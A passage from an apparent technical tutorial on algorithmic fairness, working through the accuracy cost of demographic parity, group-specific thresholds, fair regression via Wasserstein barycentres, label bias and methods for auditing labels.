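| 50 | 0.028 | 0.169 | 0.360 | 0.201 |

The summed error was already 0.275 without any correction, well above 0.197. With a weight of 5, the gap fell from 0.189 to 0.032. The summed error rose by only 0.020, while the lower bound rose by 0.157. Someone who used the rise in the bound to predict the increase in error would have expected an increase about eight times as large as the one Zhao and Gordon measured.

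Raising the weight from 5 to 50 increased the summed error by another 0.065 and reduced the gap by only 0.004. The theorem does not explain this increase, because the bound rose by only 0.004 in the same step. The rising error is consistent with the theorem, and Zhao and Gordon present it as confirmation of their theory, but the more likely cause is that the training method discarded useful information without making the decisions much more equal.

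Zhao and Gordon also report the sum and the difference of the error rates, which together give the rate for each group. With a weight of 5, the error rate rose more for women (from about 8.0% to 9.5%) than for men (from about 19.5% to 20.1%).

The paper also has a more encouraging theorem, which gives an upper limit on the difference between the groups' error rates. The limit is the sum of three quantities: the noise in each group's labels, the total variation distance between the groups' data, and the disagreement between the groups' best decision rules. Hiding group membership reduces the distance, but the sum is always at least the difference in base rates. On Adult the limit is therefore at least 0.197, while the actual difference in error rates was 0.115 before any correction and stayed between 0.106 and 0.116 throughout.

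### Overall error and the smaller group

An organization often cares about its overall error rate, which weights each group by its share of the population. With shares p₀ and p₁, the argument above gives

overall error ≥ p₀|b₀ − q| + p₁|b₁ − q|.

Moving the common rate q towards one group's base rate helps that group and hurts the other by the same number of percentage points, so it pays to favour the larger group. The right-hand side is smallest when q equals the larger group's base rate, which leaves

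overall error ≥ (smaller group's share) × |b₀ − b₁|.

*Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* (Xian, Yin and Zhao, 2022) gives a general formula for labels that the features determine completely, which reduces to this one when there are two groups and two outcomes. Women are 32.7% of the population in the Adult dataset, so the bound is 0.327 × 0.197, or about 0.064. In the running example, where the groups are the same size, the bound is 0.15, or 30 mistakes in 200 decisions.

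A low overall error rate can hide a high error rate in a minority group. Suppose there are 900 blue applicants and 100 green ones, with the same base rates of 50% and 20%. A programme with perfect information about who is qualified can select 450 blue applicants and 50 green ones, and its only mistakes are the 30 unqualified green applicants it selects. Its overall error rate is 3%, but the error rate in the green group is 30%. Zhao and Gordon's sum gives the two groups' error rates equal weight, regardless of the groups' sizes.

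### The most accurate rule that satisfies parity

Real decision makers usually don't know who is qualified and have only uncertain scores. Suppose each score s is the true probability that a person is qualified, given what the decision maker knows. Selecting that person is a mistake with probability 1 − s, and rejecting them is a mistake with probability s. Selecting someone with a score of 0.9 instead of rejecting them therefore lowers the expected number of mistakes by 0.8, while selecting someone with a score of 0.3 raises it by 0.4. Without a parity requirement, the most accurate rule selects everyone whose score is above 1/2.

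Under parity, the two selection rates have to move together. Suppose the blue group, group 0, has the higher selection rate at a cut-off of 1/2. The programme then needs a blue cut-off t₀ above 1/2 and a green cut-off t₁ below it. If it raises both selection rates slightly, by the same small amount, the new blue trainees have scores near t₀ and each saves 2t₀ − 1 mistakes. The new green trainees have scores near t₁ and each adds 1 − 2t₁. The numbers of new trainees are in proportion to p₀ and p₁. At the best common rate, the savings and the additions balance:

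p₀(2t₀ − 1) = p₁(1 − 2t₁).

If λ stands for the value of both sides, the cut-offs are

t₀ = 1/2 + λ/(2p₀) and t₁ = 1/2 − λ/(2p₁).

The decision maker increases λ from zero until the selection rates match. The smaller group's cut-off moves further because each percentage point of its selection rate involves fewer people. If the blue group is 80% of applicants and λ is 0.08, the blue cut-off rises to 0.55 and the green one falls to 0.30.

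Menon and Williamson (2017; final version 2018), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, proved that the best rule gives each group its own constant cut-off when the classifier can use the group attribute. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*, gave these cut-offs explicitly for any permitted gap. Their method trains an ordinary model and then searches for the single number λ, so changing the permitted gap does not require retraining.

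Here is how it works for 100 blue and 100 green applicants with the following scores.

| Score | Blue applicants | Green applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 0 |
| About 0.03 | 0 | 70 |

Of the 70 green applicants in the last row, 2 are expected to be qualified. In total, the scores imply 50 qualified blue applicants and 20 qualified green ones, as in the running example.

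With a cut-off of 1/2 for everyone, the programme selects 60 blue applicants and 20 green ones. The blue group has 14 expected mistakes: 4 among applicants scoring 0.9, 8 among those scoring 0.6 and 2 among those rejected. The green group has 10, for a total of 24.

Both groups have a share of one half, so the cut-offs are 1/2 + λ for the blue group and 1/2 − λ for the green group. At λ = 0.4 they are 0.9 and 0.1. The programme selects the 30 green applicants who score 0.3 or more, and it draws 30 blue trainees by lot from the 40 who score exactly 0.9. Zeng and colleagues' general rule includes such lotteries for people exactly at the cut-off. The expected number of mistakes is now 26 in the blue group and 14 in the green group, a total of 40. Selecting 20 from each group would produce 44, and selecting 40 from each group about 41.

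The error rates sum to 0.24 before the change and 0.40 after, so parity adds 0.16. Zhao and Gordon's bound of 0.30 is lower than the total error after the change but higher than the added error.

Part of this increase comes from selecting 60 people under parity instead of 80. If the programme has exactly 60 places either way, the fairer comparison is with the 60 highest scorers, who are all 50 people at 0.9 and 10 of those at 0.6. Of these, 51 should finish the course, compared with 45 under parity. Expected mistakes then rise from 28 to 40, or by 12 instead of 16.

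### The cost of closing part of the gap

A decision maker can also stop before the gap reaches zero. In the example, the cheapest changes come first.

| Permitted gap | Blue selected | Green selected | Expected mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 60 | 20 | 24 |
| 0.20 | 40 | 20 | 28 |
| 0.10 | 40 | 30 | 32 |
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 40 |

The programme first rejects blue applicants at 0.6, who are nearly as likely to be unqualified as qualified. It then accepts green applicants at 0.3, and finally rejects blue applicants at 0.9. Halving the gap from 0.40 to 0.20 adds 4 mistakes, and closing the last 0.10 adds 8. Menon and Williamson proved that the added error is always a convex function of the permitted gap, so each further reduction adds at least as much error as the last one of the same size.

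The same pattern appears in data. In *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity*, Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) set group cut-offs on the Adult dataset and averaged the results over 1,000 repetitions. Accuracy was 80.8% at a gap of 0.135, 80.5% at 0.096, 80.0% at 0.054 and 79.4% at 0.013. Each step reduced the gap by about 0.04, and the loss of accuracy grew from 0.3 percentage points in the first step to 0.6 in the last. When they set the target gap to zero, accuracy was 79.1% and a gap of 0.008 remained, because the right cut-offs can only be estimated from a finite sample. They prove that this estimation can add further error, which shrinks as the sample grows.

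Threshold adjustment lets the user choose the gap directly. According to *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024), adversarial training only lets the user change the weight on the adversary and see what gap results. Zhao and Gordon, for example, raised this weight from 5 to 50.

### When the classifier cannot use the group attribute

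Where separate cut-offs are impossible or unlawful, the classifier cannot use the group attribute. Menon and Williamson also derived the best rule for this case. Its cut-off varies from person to person, rising with the probability that someone with those features belongs to the group with the higher selection rate. A person outside that group can therefore face a stricter cut-off for resembling its members.

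This can cause more error than using the group attribute openly. In the earlier example of two districts, 60% of northern applicants and 10% of southern applicants are qualified. The north is home to 80 of the 100 blue applicants and 20 of the 100 green applicants.

| Rule | Blue selected | Green selected | Expected mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate, no parity | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| Parity, using district and group | 20 | 20 | 62 |
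| Parity, using district only | 0 | 0 | 70 |

A classifier that uses only the district satisfies parity only if it selects the same share of applicants from both districts. Each northern applicant it selects reduces the expected number of mistakes by 0.2, but each southern one increases it by 0.8, so the most accurate district-only parity rule selects nobody and makes 70 mistakes. Any such rule that selects someone makes more mistakes. If the programme can also use the group attribute, it can select all 20 northern green applicants and draw 20 of the 80 northern blue ones by lot.

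### Why the base-rate difference is not enough

Xian and colleagues calculated the exact minimum error under parity for any number of groups and outcomes. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula starts from each person's score, the probability that the correct answer is yes. Selecting the person moves the score to 1, rejecting them moves it to 0, and the distance moved is the probability that the decision is a mistake. A score of 0.3, for example, moves 0.7 if the person is selected and 0.3 if they are rejected. The minimum error is the smallest total movement that sends the same share of each group to 1. It depends on the whole distribution of scores, so two problems with the same base rates can have very different minimum errors.

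Parity sometimes adds no error even when base rates differ. Suppose 40 of the 100 people in each group have high scores, 0.9 in one group and 0.7 in the other, and everyone else scores 0.1. The base rates are 42% and 34%. Using a cut-off of 1/2 for both groups selects 40 people from each, so the most accurate rule already satisfies parity.

Parity can add error even when base rates are equal. Hedden's two rooms of coins have equal base rates, so Zhao and Gordon's bound is zero, but the most accurate predictor still fails parity. Predicting heads for two more coins in room B, each with a 40% chance of heads, equalizes the rates of predicted heads with the smallest increase in error, 0.4 expected mistakes. Zhao and Gordon concluded that, when the features determine the label completely, parity adds no error exactly when base rates are equal. Xian and colleagues point out that equal base rates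 no longer guarantee this when the features leave the label uncertain.

### Numeric predictions

Many models predict a quantity, such as a salary, instead of making a yes-or-no decision. Parity then means that the predictions have the same distribution in every group, a condition called strong demographic parity. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, found the most accurate way to achieve this when the model can use the group attribute and error is measured by average squared error.

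Their rule compares people by their rank within their own group. It averages a person's original prediction with that of someone at the same rank in the other group, weighting each by its group's share. Suppose there are nine blue candidates and three green ones, with a third of each group at each of three ranks. Predicted salaries are in thousands of dollars.

| Rank within group | Blue, original | Green, original | Both, under parity |
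|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 30 | 26 | 29 |
| Middle | 40 | 32 | 38 |
| Highest | 60 | 40 | 55 |

At the highest rank, the new prediction is 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55. This lowers a blue candidate's prediction by 5 and raises a green candidate's by 15. Predictions move further for green, the smaller group, as its cut-off did in classification. The total of all twelve predicted salaries stays the same.

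The new distribution is called a Wasserstein barycentre. One can measure the distance between two distributions by the average squared amount that predictions must move to turn one into the other, using the cheapest plan. For single numbers the cheapest plan keeps everyone in the same order, which is why ranks matter. The barycentre is the distribution with the smallest average distance to the groups' original distributions, weighted by group size. Chzhen and colleagues proved that this smallest average is exactly the squared error that parity adds to the best possible predictor. With two groups it equals

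p₀ × p₁ × (average squared difference between people of equal rank).

In the example, the differences are 4, 8 and 20. The average of their squares is 160, so the added error is 0.75 × 0.25 × 160 = 30. Unlike Zhao and Gordon's bound, this figure excludes the errors the model would make anyway.

The result is about accuracy and does not establish that people at equal ranks deserve equal salaries. Chzhen and colleagues motivate the rule with market salaries that may be discriminatory. Matching ranks is a way to correct that bias if skills have the same distribution in each group. Otherwise, the rule pays some people more than others with the same skills.

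A data producer can apply the rule to any trained model, and needs only unlabelled records to estimate the ranks. For this version, which adds a tiny amount of random noise to break ties, Chzhen and colleagues prove that the largest parity gap at any threshold is on average at most 6/√(N + 1), where N is the number of unlabelled records in the smaller group's sample. This bound is about 0.06 with 10,000 records and about 0.19 with 1,000. *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* applies the same idea to the data, creating a representation that is meant to make ordinary training produce approximately the barycentre predictions.

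Partial parity adds comparatively little error here. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) describes a path from each group's original distribution to the barycentre. Moving 1 − √α of the way along it leaves a fraction α of the original unfairness, so moving each prediction halfway leaves a quarter. In the salary example, the highest-ranked blue candidate would then get 57.5 and the highest-ranked green one 47.5, and the added squared error would be 7.5, compared with 30 under full parity.

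Squared error does not suit every problem, so Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to many other measures of error in *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity*. They train a separate predictor for each group and convert each prediction to a rank within the group. Then they fit one non-decreasing curve from rank to final prediction, using everyone's outcomes and the measure of error that suits the problem. Ranks have the same distribution in both groups, so any such curve satisfies parity, and they only need to find the most accurate one.

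For squared error, the best curve is the weighted average that Chzhen and colleagues found. For a count, such as the number of daily activities a person needs help with, the best curve averages the expected counts. If people at the same rank in two equally large groups have expected counts of 1 and 3, both get 2. For absolute error there is usually no formula, but the method can still estimate the curve from data. The theory requires that placing someone with a higher original prediction below someone with a lower one never reduce the total error, which is true for the common measures of error.

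Feng and colleagues tested the method on 1,994 US communities, predicting the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of violent crime rates with parity across four racial categories. Over 100 random divisions of the data, the method had lower prediction error than an earlier method for fair quantiles and kept the largest gap at any threshold small. The earlier method finds the parity predictor closest to the unconstrained one, which may not be the most accurate parity predictor.

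They also simulated data with occasional extreme outcomes, in which belonging to one group raised the outcome by either 1 or 5 units. Parity reduced accuracy more when the shift was 5. Under squared error, the formula above gives an added error of 0.25 for a shift of 1 between equally large groups and 6.25 for a shift of 5. Their simulation used a measure that penalizes large errors less heavily, so these figures indicate only roughly how fast the added error grows with the shift.

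## Checking whether labels are equally reliable across groups

The previous section counted an error whenever a prediction disagreed with the recorded label. But a label records what somebody noticed, diagnosed or typed into a database, and people may do this less reliably for one group than for another, a problem researchers call label bias. When labels are biased, a rule can match them less often than another rule does and still make fewer actual mistakes.

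### Three explanations for one gap

Suppose a classifier flags lung disease in 40% of men's chest X-rays and 24% of women's. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, distinguish three ways data can differ between groups. Let T be the true outcome, here whether the patient has the disease, and Y the recorded label.

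- Prevalence, where P(T | A) differs: the disease is more common among the men in the data.
- Presentation, where P(X | T, A) differs: men and women have the disease equally often, but it looks different on women's scans, perhaps because doctors refer women earlier, when the signs are faint.
- Annotation, where P(Y | T, A) differs: the disease is equally common and equally visible, but the training records list fewer of the women's cases, so the classifier has learned to miss them.

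*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) gives an example of biased annotation in which a language model extracts disease labels from radiology reports less accurately in some languages than in others.

Each explanation calls for a different response. If more men are ill, flagging both sexes equally often would miss sick men or alarm healthy women, though the hospital may still want to address whatever makes men ill. If the disease looks different in women, the classifier needs better scans or more examples of early disease. If the records are wrong, someone has to correct them. Jones and Glocker stress that no one can tell from the data alone which explanation is right.

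### Equal groups with unequal records

In the training programme example, suppose that 40 of the 100 blue applicants and 40 of the 100 green applicants would complete the course. The programme's database labels all 40 of these blue applicants as qualified but only 60% of the green ones, so it shows a green base rate of 24%.

A rule that selects the 40 qualified people in each group makes no mistakes. Scored against the database, it appears to make 16, for an accuracy of 92%. A rule that copies the database scores 100% but rejects 16 qualified green applicants. The base-rate theorem implies that the measured error rates under parity must add up to at least 0.16, but here all of that measured error comes from errors in the records.

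A real classifier produces only uncertain scores. If the database misses qualified green applicants at random, training on it reduces each green applicant's score to 60% of its true value.

| True chance of finishing | Applicants in each group | Learned blue score | Learned green score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 30 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| 0.60 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 0.02 | 0.012 |

With a cut-off of 1/2, a blue applicant needs a 50% chance of finishing and a green one needs 83% (0.5 divided by 0.6). The programme therefore selects 50 blue applicants and 30 green ones.

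| Rule | Blue selected | Green selected | Expected mistakes, by the records | Expected true mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off of 1/2 | 50 | 30 | 33.6 | 28 |
| Parity at 50% | 50 | 50 | 39.2 | 24 |
| Parity at 30% | 30 | 30 | 37.6 | 32 |

Selecting 50 from each group appears to add 5.6 mistakes when measured against the records, but it actually removes 4. Parity does not determine what the common rate should be, and choosing it by measured accuracy would mean selecting 30 from each group, which is worse than having no parity requirement. The programme should take the common rate from the group with reliable labels. If there were more than 1.4 times as many blue applicants as green ones, choosing by measured accuracy would also give 50%, because a 30% rate would then reject more good blue applicants.

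### Unequal groups with unequal records

Now suppose that 40 blue applicants and 30 green ones would finish, and that the database again lists 60% of the green ones, or 18. The recorded gap is 0.22, of which poor record-keeping explains 0.12. Parity closes the whole gap, so it overcorrects by 0.10, the real difference between the groups' completion rates.

If the programme knows who is qualified and selects 40 from each group, it accepts 10 unqualified green applicants. Copying the records would reject 12 qualified green applicants, so parity still makes slightly fewer mistakes. With a good estimate of the recording rate, the programme could avoid both errors by giving the green group 18/0.6 = 30 places.

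### Records that rank people wrongly

In both examples the database misses people at random, which lowers every green applicant's score by the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged. Suppose instead that 40 applicants in each group would finish, but that the database misses almost all evening students, all of whom are green.

| Green applicants | Number | Would finish | Recorded as finishing | Learned score |
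|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day students | 20 | 16 | 16 | 0.8 |
| Evening students | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0.1 |
| School leavers | 20 | 6 | 6 | 0.3 |
| Others | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The totals are again 40 qualified and 24 recorded. Under parity the green group gets the right number of places, 40, but they go to the day students and the school leavers, only 22 of whom will finish. If the places had gone to the day and evening students, 34 would have finished.

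Adjusting the threshold cannot help, because a lower cut-off only selects more people from the same ranked list. The programme has to find out what happened to its evening students.

### Records with too many positives

Arrest records can err in the other direction. Suppose 20 of 100 people released from prison in each group commit another offence. Police arrest 10 of the blue offenders. They patrol the green district more heavily and arrest 16 of the green offenders, along with 8 of the released green people who did nothing. The recorded reoffending rates are 10% for the blue group and 24% for the green group.

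A tool that assigns extra supervision by copying these records would supervise 8 innocent green people and miss 10 blue offenders and 4 green ones. Supervising 20 people from each group would be the right number, but this can't be seen from either recorded rate. If wrongful arrests followed a pattern, such as being more common among people who live on heavily patrolled streets, the ranking would also be wrong. Being selected is a burden here, so extra positive labels harm the group that receives them.

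*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) cites research on how policing that targets poorer neighbourhoods biases crime data against Black Americans. The problem affects COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants from one Florida county, which is often used in fairness research. *Unlocking Fairness* (Wick, Panda and Tristan, 2019) points out that the dataset's label for reoffending covers only two years and relies on the assumption that every crime is caught.

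### Health costs as a stand-in for illness

A label can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help. The program's risk score predicted the cost of a patient's care. Because Black patients had less access to care, health systems spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

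Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing this disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The remedy was to predict illness instead of cost. Demographic parity might have made matters worse, because if 12% of the patients had been Black, it would have cut their share of the help from 17.7% to 12%.

### Which constraints recover the best classifier

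In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) asked when training on biased data with a fairness constraint would produce the classifier that is best for the true outcomes. In their model, the best classifier selects the same share of each group and makes random errors at the same rate in both, so the true base rates are equal. They then bias the training data by either removing a random subset of the disadvantaged group's positive records or relabeling a random subset of them as negative.

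One constraint, equal opportunity, requires equal true-positive rates across groups but, unlike equalized odds, allows false-positive rates to differ. Reweighting instead gives the disadvantaged group's positive records more weight in training.

| Method | Positives missing | Positives relabelled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Recovers | Recovers | Recovers |
| Equalized odds | Recovers | Fails | Fails |
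| Reweighting | Recovers | Recovers | Fails |

When labels are wrong, the correct rule can violate equalized odds, as in the example with 40 qualified applicants in each group. The rule selects every applicant with a positive label in both groups, so the measured true-positive rates are equal. But it also selects 16 of the 76 green applicants with negative labels, so the measured false-positive rate is 21% for green applicants and zero for blue applicants.

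Parity fails when positive records are missing. Suppose there are 100 blue and 100 green applicants, half of each group is qualified, and 25 of the qualified green applicants never enter the data. The correct rule selects 50 of the 100 blue applicants and 25 of the remaining 75 green ones. Enforcing parity on these data requires selecting unqualified green applicants or rejecting qualified blue ones. When the bias relabels positives instead, nobody is removed, so the correct rule still selects equal shares of both groups and satisfies parity, although Blum and Stangl say that parity has similar limitations in this case.

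Missing records and wrong labels can cancel out in the base rate. Suppose that 100 of 400 green applicants are qualified, that two-thirds of the unqualified ones are missing from the data, and that half of the qualified ones have negative labels. The data then show 50 positives among 200 people. The recorded base rate is 25%, the same as the true rate, so reweighting corrects nothing. Equal recorded base rates therefore do not prove that the labels are sound.

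Equal opportunity succeeds in this model only if the disadvantaged group is not too large and the true outcomes are not too unpredictable. For example, it works if the group makes up at most a third of the population and the best classifier's error rate is below 25%. The proof also assumes unlimited data and that the data are damaged at random. In the example with the missing evening students, selecting the best 40 green applicants includes 85% of those who would finish but only 75% of those recorded as finishing, so a constraint based on the recorded labels would use the wrong rate.

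*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extended the result to other constraints, kinds of bias and data distributions, provided the best classifier is fair and robust. Results for reweighting are more mixed. *How to be fair?* (2024) reports that one version, called reweighing, corrected for missing records but not for biased labels.

### Simulating the true labels

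Wick and colleagues tested whether parity reduces accuracy when the labels are biased. They treated the COMPAS labels as the truth, then corrupted them differently by group. They trained classifiers on the corrupted labels and scored them against both the corrupted and the original labels. In their main experiments, they first sampled the data so that the two groups had the same true base rate.

Fairer classifiers sometimes scored lower than ordinarily trained ones on the corrupted labels, but they scored higher on the original labels, and their advantage grew with the amount of corruption. When Wick and colleagues kept the real difference between the groups in COMPAS, parity reduced accuracy until the label bias was large enough, then improved it. The same happens in the example with 40 and 30 qualified applicants.

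They also removed positive records of the disadvantaged group from the training data. Classifiers that enforced parity on these data overcompensated and selected that group too often. A classifier that enforced parity on a separate, representative set of unlabelled records kept the selection rates nearly equal. A programme with incomplete training data can therefore check parity on its full list of applicants, because this check requires no labels.

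The result for equal groups depends heavily on the assumption that the groups are equal. Reviewers for the NeurIPS 2019 conference accepted the paper for its ideas but found its experimental validation lacking.

### Why the same label errors do more harm in some datasets

Ceccon and colleagues changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative in the training data and left the test labels unchanged. They then measured the difference between the groups' true-positive rates. They also used the AUC to measure how well the other features predicted group membership. The AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a random member of one group a higher score than a random member of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

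| Dataset and group attribute | AUC for predicting group | Gap with no labels changed | 20% changed | All changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| NIH chest X-rays, sex | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Folktables employment, race | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Wrong labels widened the gap more than scarce data did. Removing 80% of the women from the Adult training data widened it only from 0.08 to 0.09, while changing 20% of the women's positive labels widened it to 0.21.

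Bias in the labels can also widen the parity gap quickly. *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* (2025) raised label bias from 0.2 to 0.4 on UTKFace, a collection of face photographs. The accuracy of ordinary training fell from 84.8% to 77.0%, and the parity gap grew from 0.062 to 0.252.

Jones and Glocker explain why it matters whether features reveal group membership. A classifier's prediction is a weighted average of the pattern in each group:

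P(Y | X) = Σₐ P(Y | X, A = a) × P(A = a | X).

If an X-ray reveals the patient's sex, the labels for that sex get almost all the weight, so the classifier learns a separate rule for women from their faulty labels. If the X-ray reveals nothing about sex, the classifier learns one rule for both groups, and the men's correct labels can outweigh the errors.

To test this, they relabelled 25% of one group's positive cases as negative in eleven combinations of medical dataset and group attribute. The AUC for predicting group ranged from 0.642, for sex from photographs of the retina, to 0.986, for sex from chest X-rays. Where the AUC was below 0.9, the relabelling caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy in combinations with a higher AUC.

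*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) makes the related point that models scoring job applications from a text representation can inherit the bias in their labels through that representation.

### Can hiding group membership help?

These results suggest a representation that hides group membership might protect a classifier from biased labels. Jones and colleagues investigated this, starting with a theorem about classifiers used on the same kind of data they were trained on.

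They divide the features into condition features, such as the signs of a disease on a scan, and group features, such as skin colour. They call a dataset unbiased if group features don't help predict the label once the condition features are known. A fair representation is "effective" if it contains no information about group and ordinary training would have produced one that does. It is "harmless" if, in deployment, it contains as much information about the label as the original features.

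The proof that it cannot be both has four steps:

1. A representation that satisfies marginal invariance can use only condition features, since group features reveal the group.
2. Ordinary training keeps whatever helps to predict the label and ignores the rest. It therefore keeps group information only if the training data are biased, so an effective representation implies biased training data.
3. A harmless representation uses only condition features yet predicts as well as all the features together. Group features therefore add nothing in deployment, which means that the deployment data are unbiased.
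4. If the training and deployment data have the same distribution, they cannot be biased and unbiased at once.

The second step fails when prevalence differs between groups. Suppose that a spot appears on a scan exactly when the patient is ill, and that 40% of men and 20% of women are ill. The spot determines the label, so the dataset is unbiased by this definition. But an ordinary representation that records only the spot carries information about sex, because spots are more common in men. The conclusion still holds, because the label is distributed differently in men and women, so any representation that determines the label must be too.

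The first step fails when an encoder can use group features to correct the condition features. Suppose men and women are ill equally often, and a blood marker is 10 units in healthy women, 20 in healthy men, and 15 units higher in anyone who is ill. An encoder can subtract the normal value for the patient's sex, which leaves 0 for everyone healthy and 15 for everyone ill. This result predicts the disease perfectly and reveals nothing about sex. If ordinary training had kept the marker and the patient's sex as separate numbers, this representation would be both effective and harmless, even on matching data. So the theorem also requires that no such correction is available.

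Even without that assumption, discarding information cannot improve the best possible prediction of the recorded label on data that match the training data. But Jones and colleagues acknowledge that discarding information may help when training data are scarce, by making it harder for a network to learn accidental patterns.

They then did 660 training runs on the same eleven combinations of dataset and attribute, comparing ordinary training with two methods for hiding group membership. One method was meant to produce marginal invariance and the other class-conditional invariance, which means that among people with the same label, the representation has the same distribution in every group. On matching data, the marginal method was about as accurate as ordinary training or less accurate, for both groups in all eleven combinations.

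To create biased training data, they altered half of one group's positive cases and tested the classifiers on unaltered data.

| Reason for the difference | Change to half of one group's positive cases | Effect of hiding group membership |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Blurred the images | Raised that group's accuracy where images strongly revealed group |
| Prevalence | Removed the cases | Little benefit |
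| Annotation | Relabelled the cases as negative | Little benefit |

On average across the three changes, hiding group membership worked better where the images revealed more about it. The rank correlation between the AUC and the change in accuracy was 0.60 for the unaltered group and 0.56 for the altered one. Where the images revealed little, the methods substantially reduced accuracy in both groups, perhaps because they removed signs of disease along with signs of group membership. The class-conditional method showed the same trends.

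The experiment treats the original medical labels as correct and adds random errors to them, so it provides little evidence about errors that follow a pattern. But it gives a data producer who suspects biased labels no reason to expect a fair representation to correct them.

### Auditing the labels

Ordinary performance checks can miss biased labels. In simulations reported in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, predictors stayed calibrated against the biased label, so checking calibration on recorded labels would not have revealed the bias. To detect it, an auditor needs evidence from outside the records.

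#### Re-annotation

The most direct method is to draw random records from each group and have experts label them again, ideally without knowing the person's group. In the example with a recorded green base rate of 24%, the auditor might re-examine 200 negative green records from a large database and find that 42 of those people, or 21%, had in fact finished. The estimated true rate is

0.24 + 0.76 × 0.21 = 0.40.

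The 95% confidence interval is about 0.36 to 0.44 if the recorded positives are correct. Where positives may be over-recorded, as with arrests, the auditor must also re-examine the positive records.

*ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) gives an example from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which annotators disagreed about whether a person's mouth was slightly open. Training on cleaned labels rather than the originals improved the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 10.18%. The labelling errors correlated with whether the person was smiling and whether the photograph was blurry.

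Re-annotating the data would not have exposed the problem Obermeyer and colleagues found, because the cost figures could all have been correct. Ceccon and colleagues recommend comparing several possible target labels, such as cost and number of chronic illnesses, before choosing one.

Statistical screening can help when experts are scarce. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) look for training labels that contradict a model's confident predictions, which lets them estimate the frequency and direction of suspected errors. However, reducing the resulting disparities with their method requires knowing which group has the cleaner labels.

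Ceccon and colleagues propose another check, which compares how well a classifier separates recorded positives from recorded negatives in each group. The check detected the errors they had introduced in nearly all their datasets, though barely in COMPAS. They acknowledge that biased data may be impossible to distinguish from a real difference between groups. For instance, a disease that is harder to see in women could produce the same warning as poor labels.

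#### Later outcomes

An auditor can also wait to see who finishes the course or repays the loan, but these outcomes usually exist only for people who were selected. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that an equal-opportunity check on selected people always finds a gap of zero. The check compares selection rates among qualified people, and when rejected people are left out, that rate is 100% in every group, however many qualified people the rule rejected.

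The programme could avoid this by using a lottery to fill a few places from the applicants it would otherwise reject. If 30% of the green lottery winners finish and only 5% of the blue ones do, the rule is rejecting more green applicants who could finish. A hospital or a court may not be able to run such a lottery safely, and would then have to rely more on re-annotation.

#### Sensitivity analysis

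When neither method gives a precise answer, the decision maker can calculate the effects of different recording rates. Suppose the blue base rate of 40% is reliable but the green rate of 24% may be too low. The mistakes below are calculated assuming that the programme can identify the qualified people in each group if it chooses parity, and that it selects exactly the people recorded as positive if it copies the records.

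| Assumed share of green positives recorded | Implied true green rate | True mistakes if it copies the records | True mistakes under parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24% | 0 | 16 |
| 80% | 30% | 6 | 10 |
| 75% | 32% | 8 | 8 |
| 60% | 40% | 16 | 0 |
| 50% | 48% | 24 | 8 |

Parity makes fewer mistakes if the database lists less than 75% of qualified green applicants. The re-annotation sample put the true green rate between 36% and 44%, which means the database lists between about 55% and 67% of qualified green applicants. That whole range is below 75%, so parity is the better of the two choices even though the exact rate is uncertain.

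To find errors in the ranking, the auditor has to estimate separate recording rates for day students, evening students and any other subgroup whose records may be worse, because a single rate cannot reveal these errors. This requires re-examining a larger sample of records.

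## Learning a fair representation with prototypes

If the training programme has checked its labels and decided to require parity, it can adjust its own thresholds, provided it makes every decision itself. But a credit bureau that supplies records to fifty banks does not control their thresholds, and a bank may prefer the most profitable rule to one that satisfies parity. The bureau can instead change the records before releasing them, so that every bank receives data that hide group membership.

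### Producer, user and regulator

In *Provably Fair Representations*, McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017) divided the work among three parties. A data producer, such as a credit bureau, trains the encoder and releases the representation. A data user, such as a bank, trains a classifier on the representation and makes the decisions. A data regulator, such as a government authority, oversees how people use the data. The producer tells the regulator how unfair any decision based on the representation could be, and tells the user how much useful information the encoder may have removed.

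The producer does not need the labels, so a bank can keep its list of past defaults private and combine it with the encoded records. McNamara and colleagues change only the features because a bank would have little reason to predict altered labels accurately. When a new customer applies for a loan, the producer encodes that person's record and passes the result to the bank.

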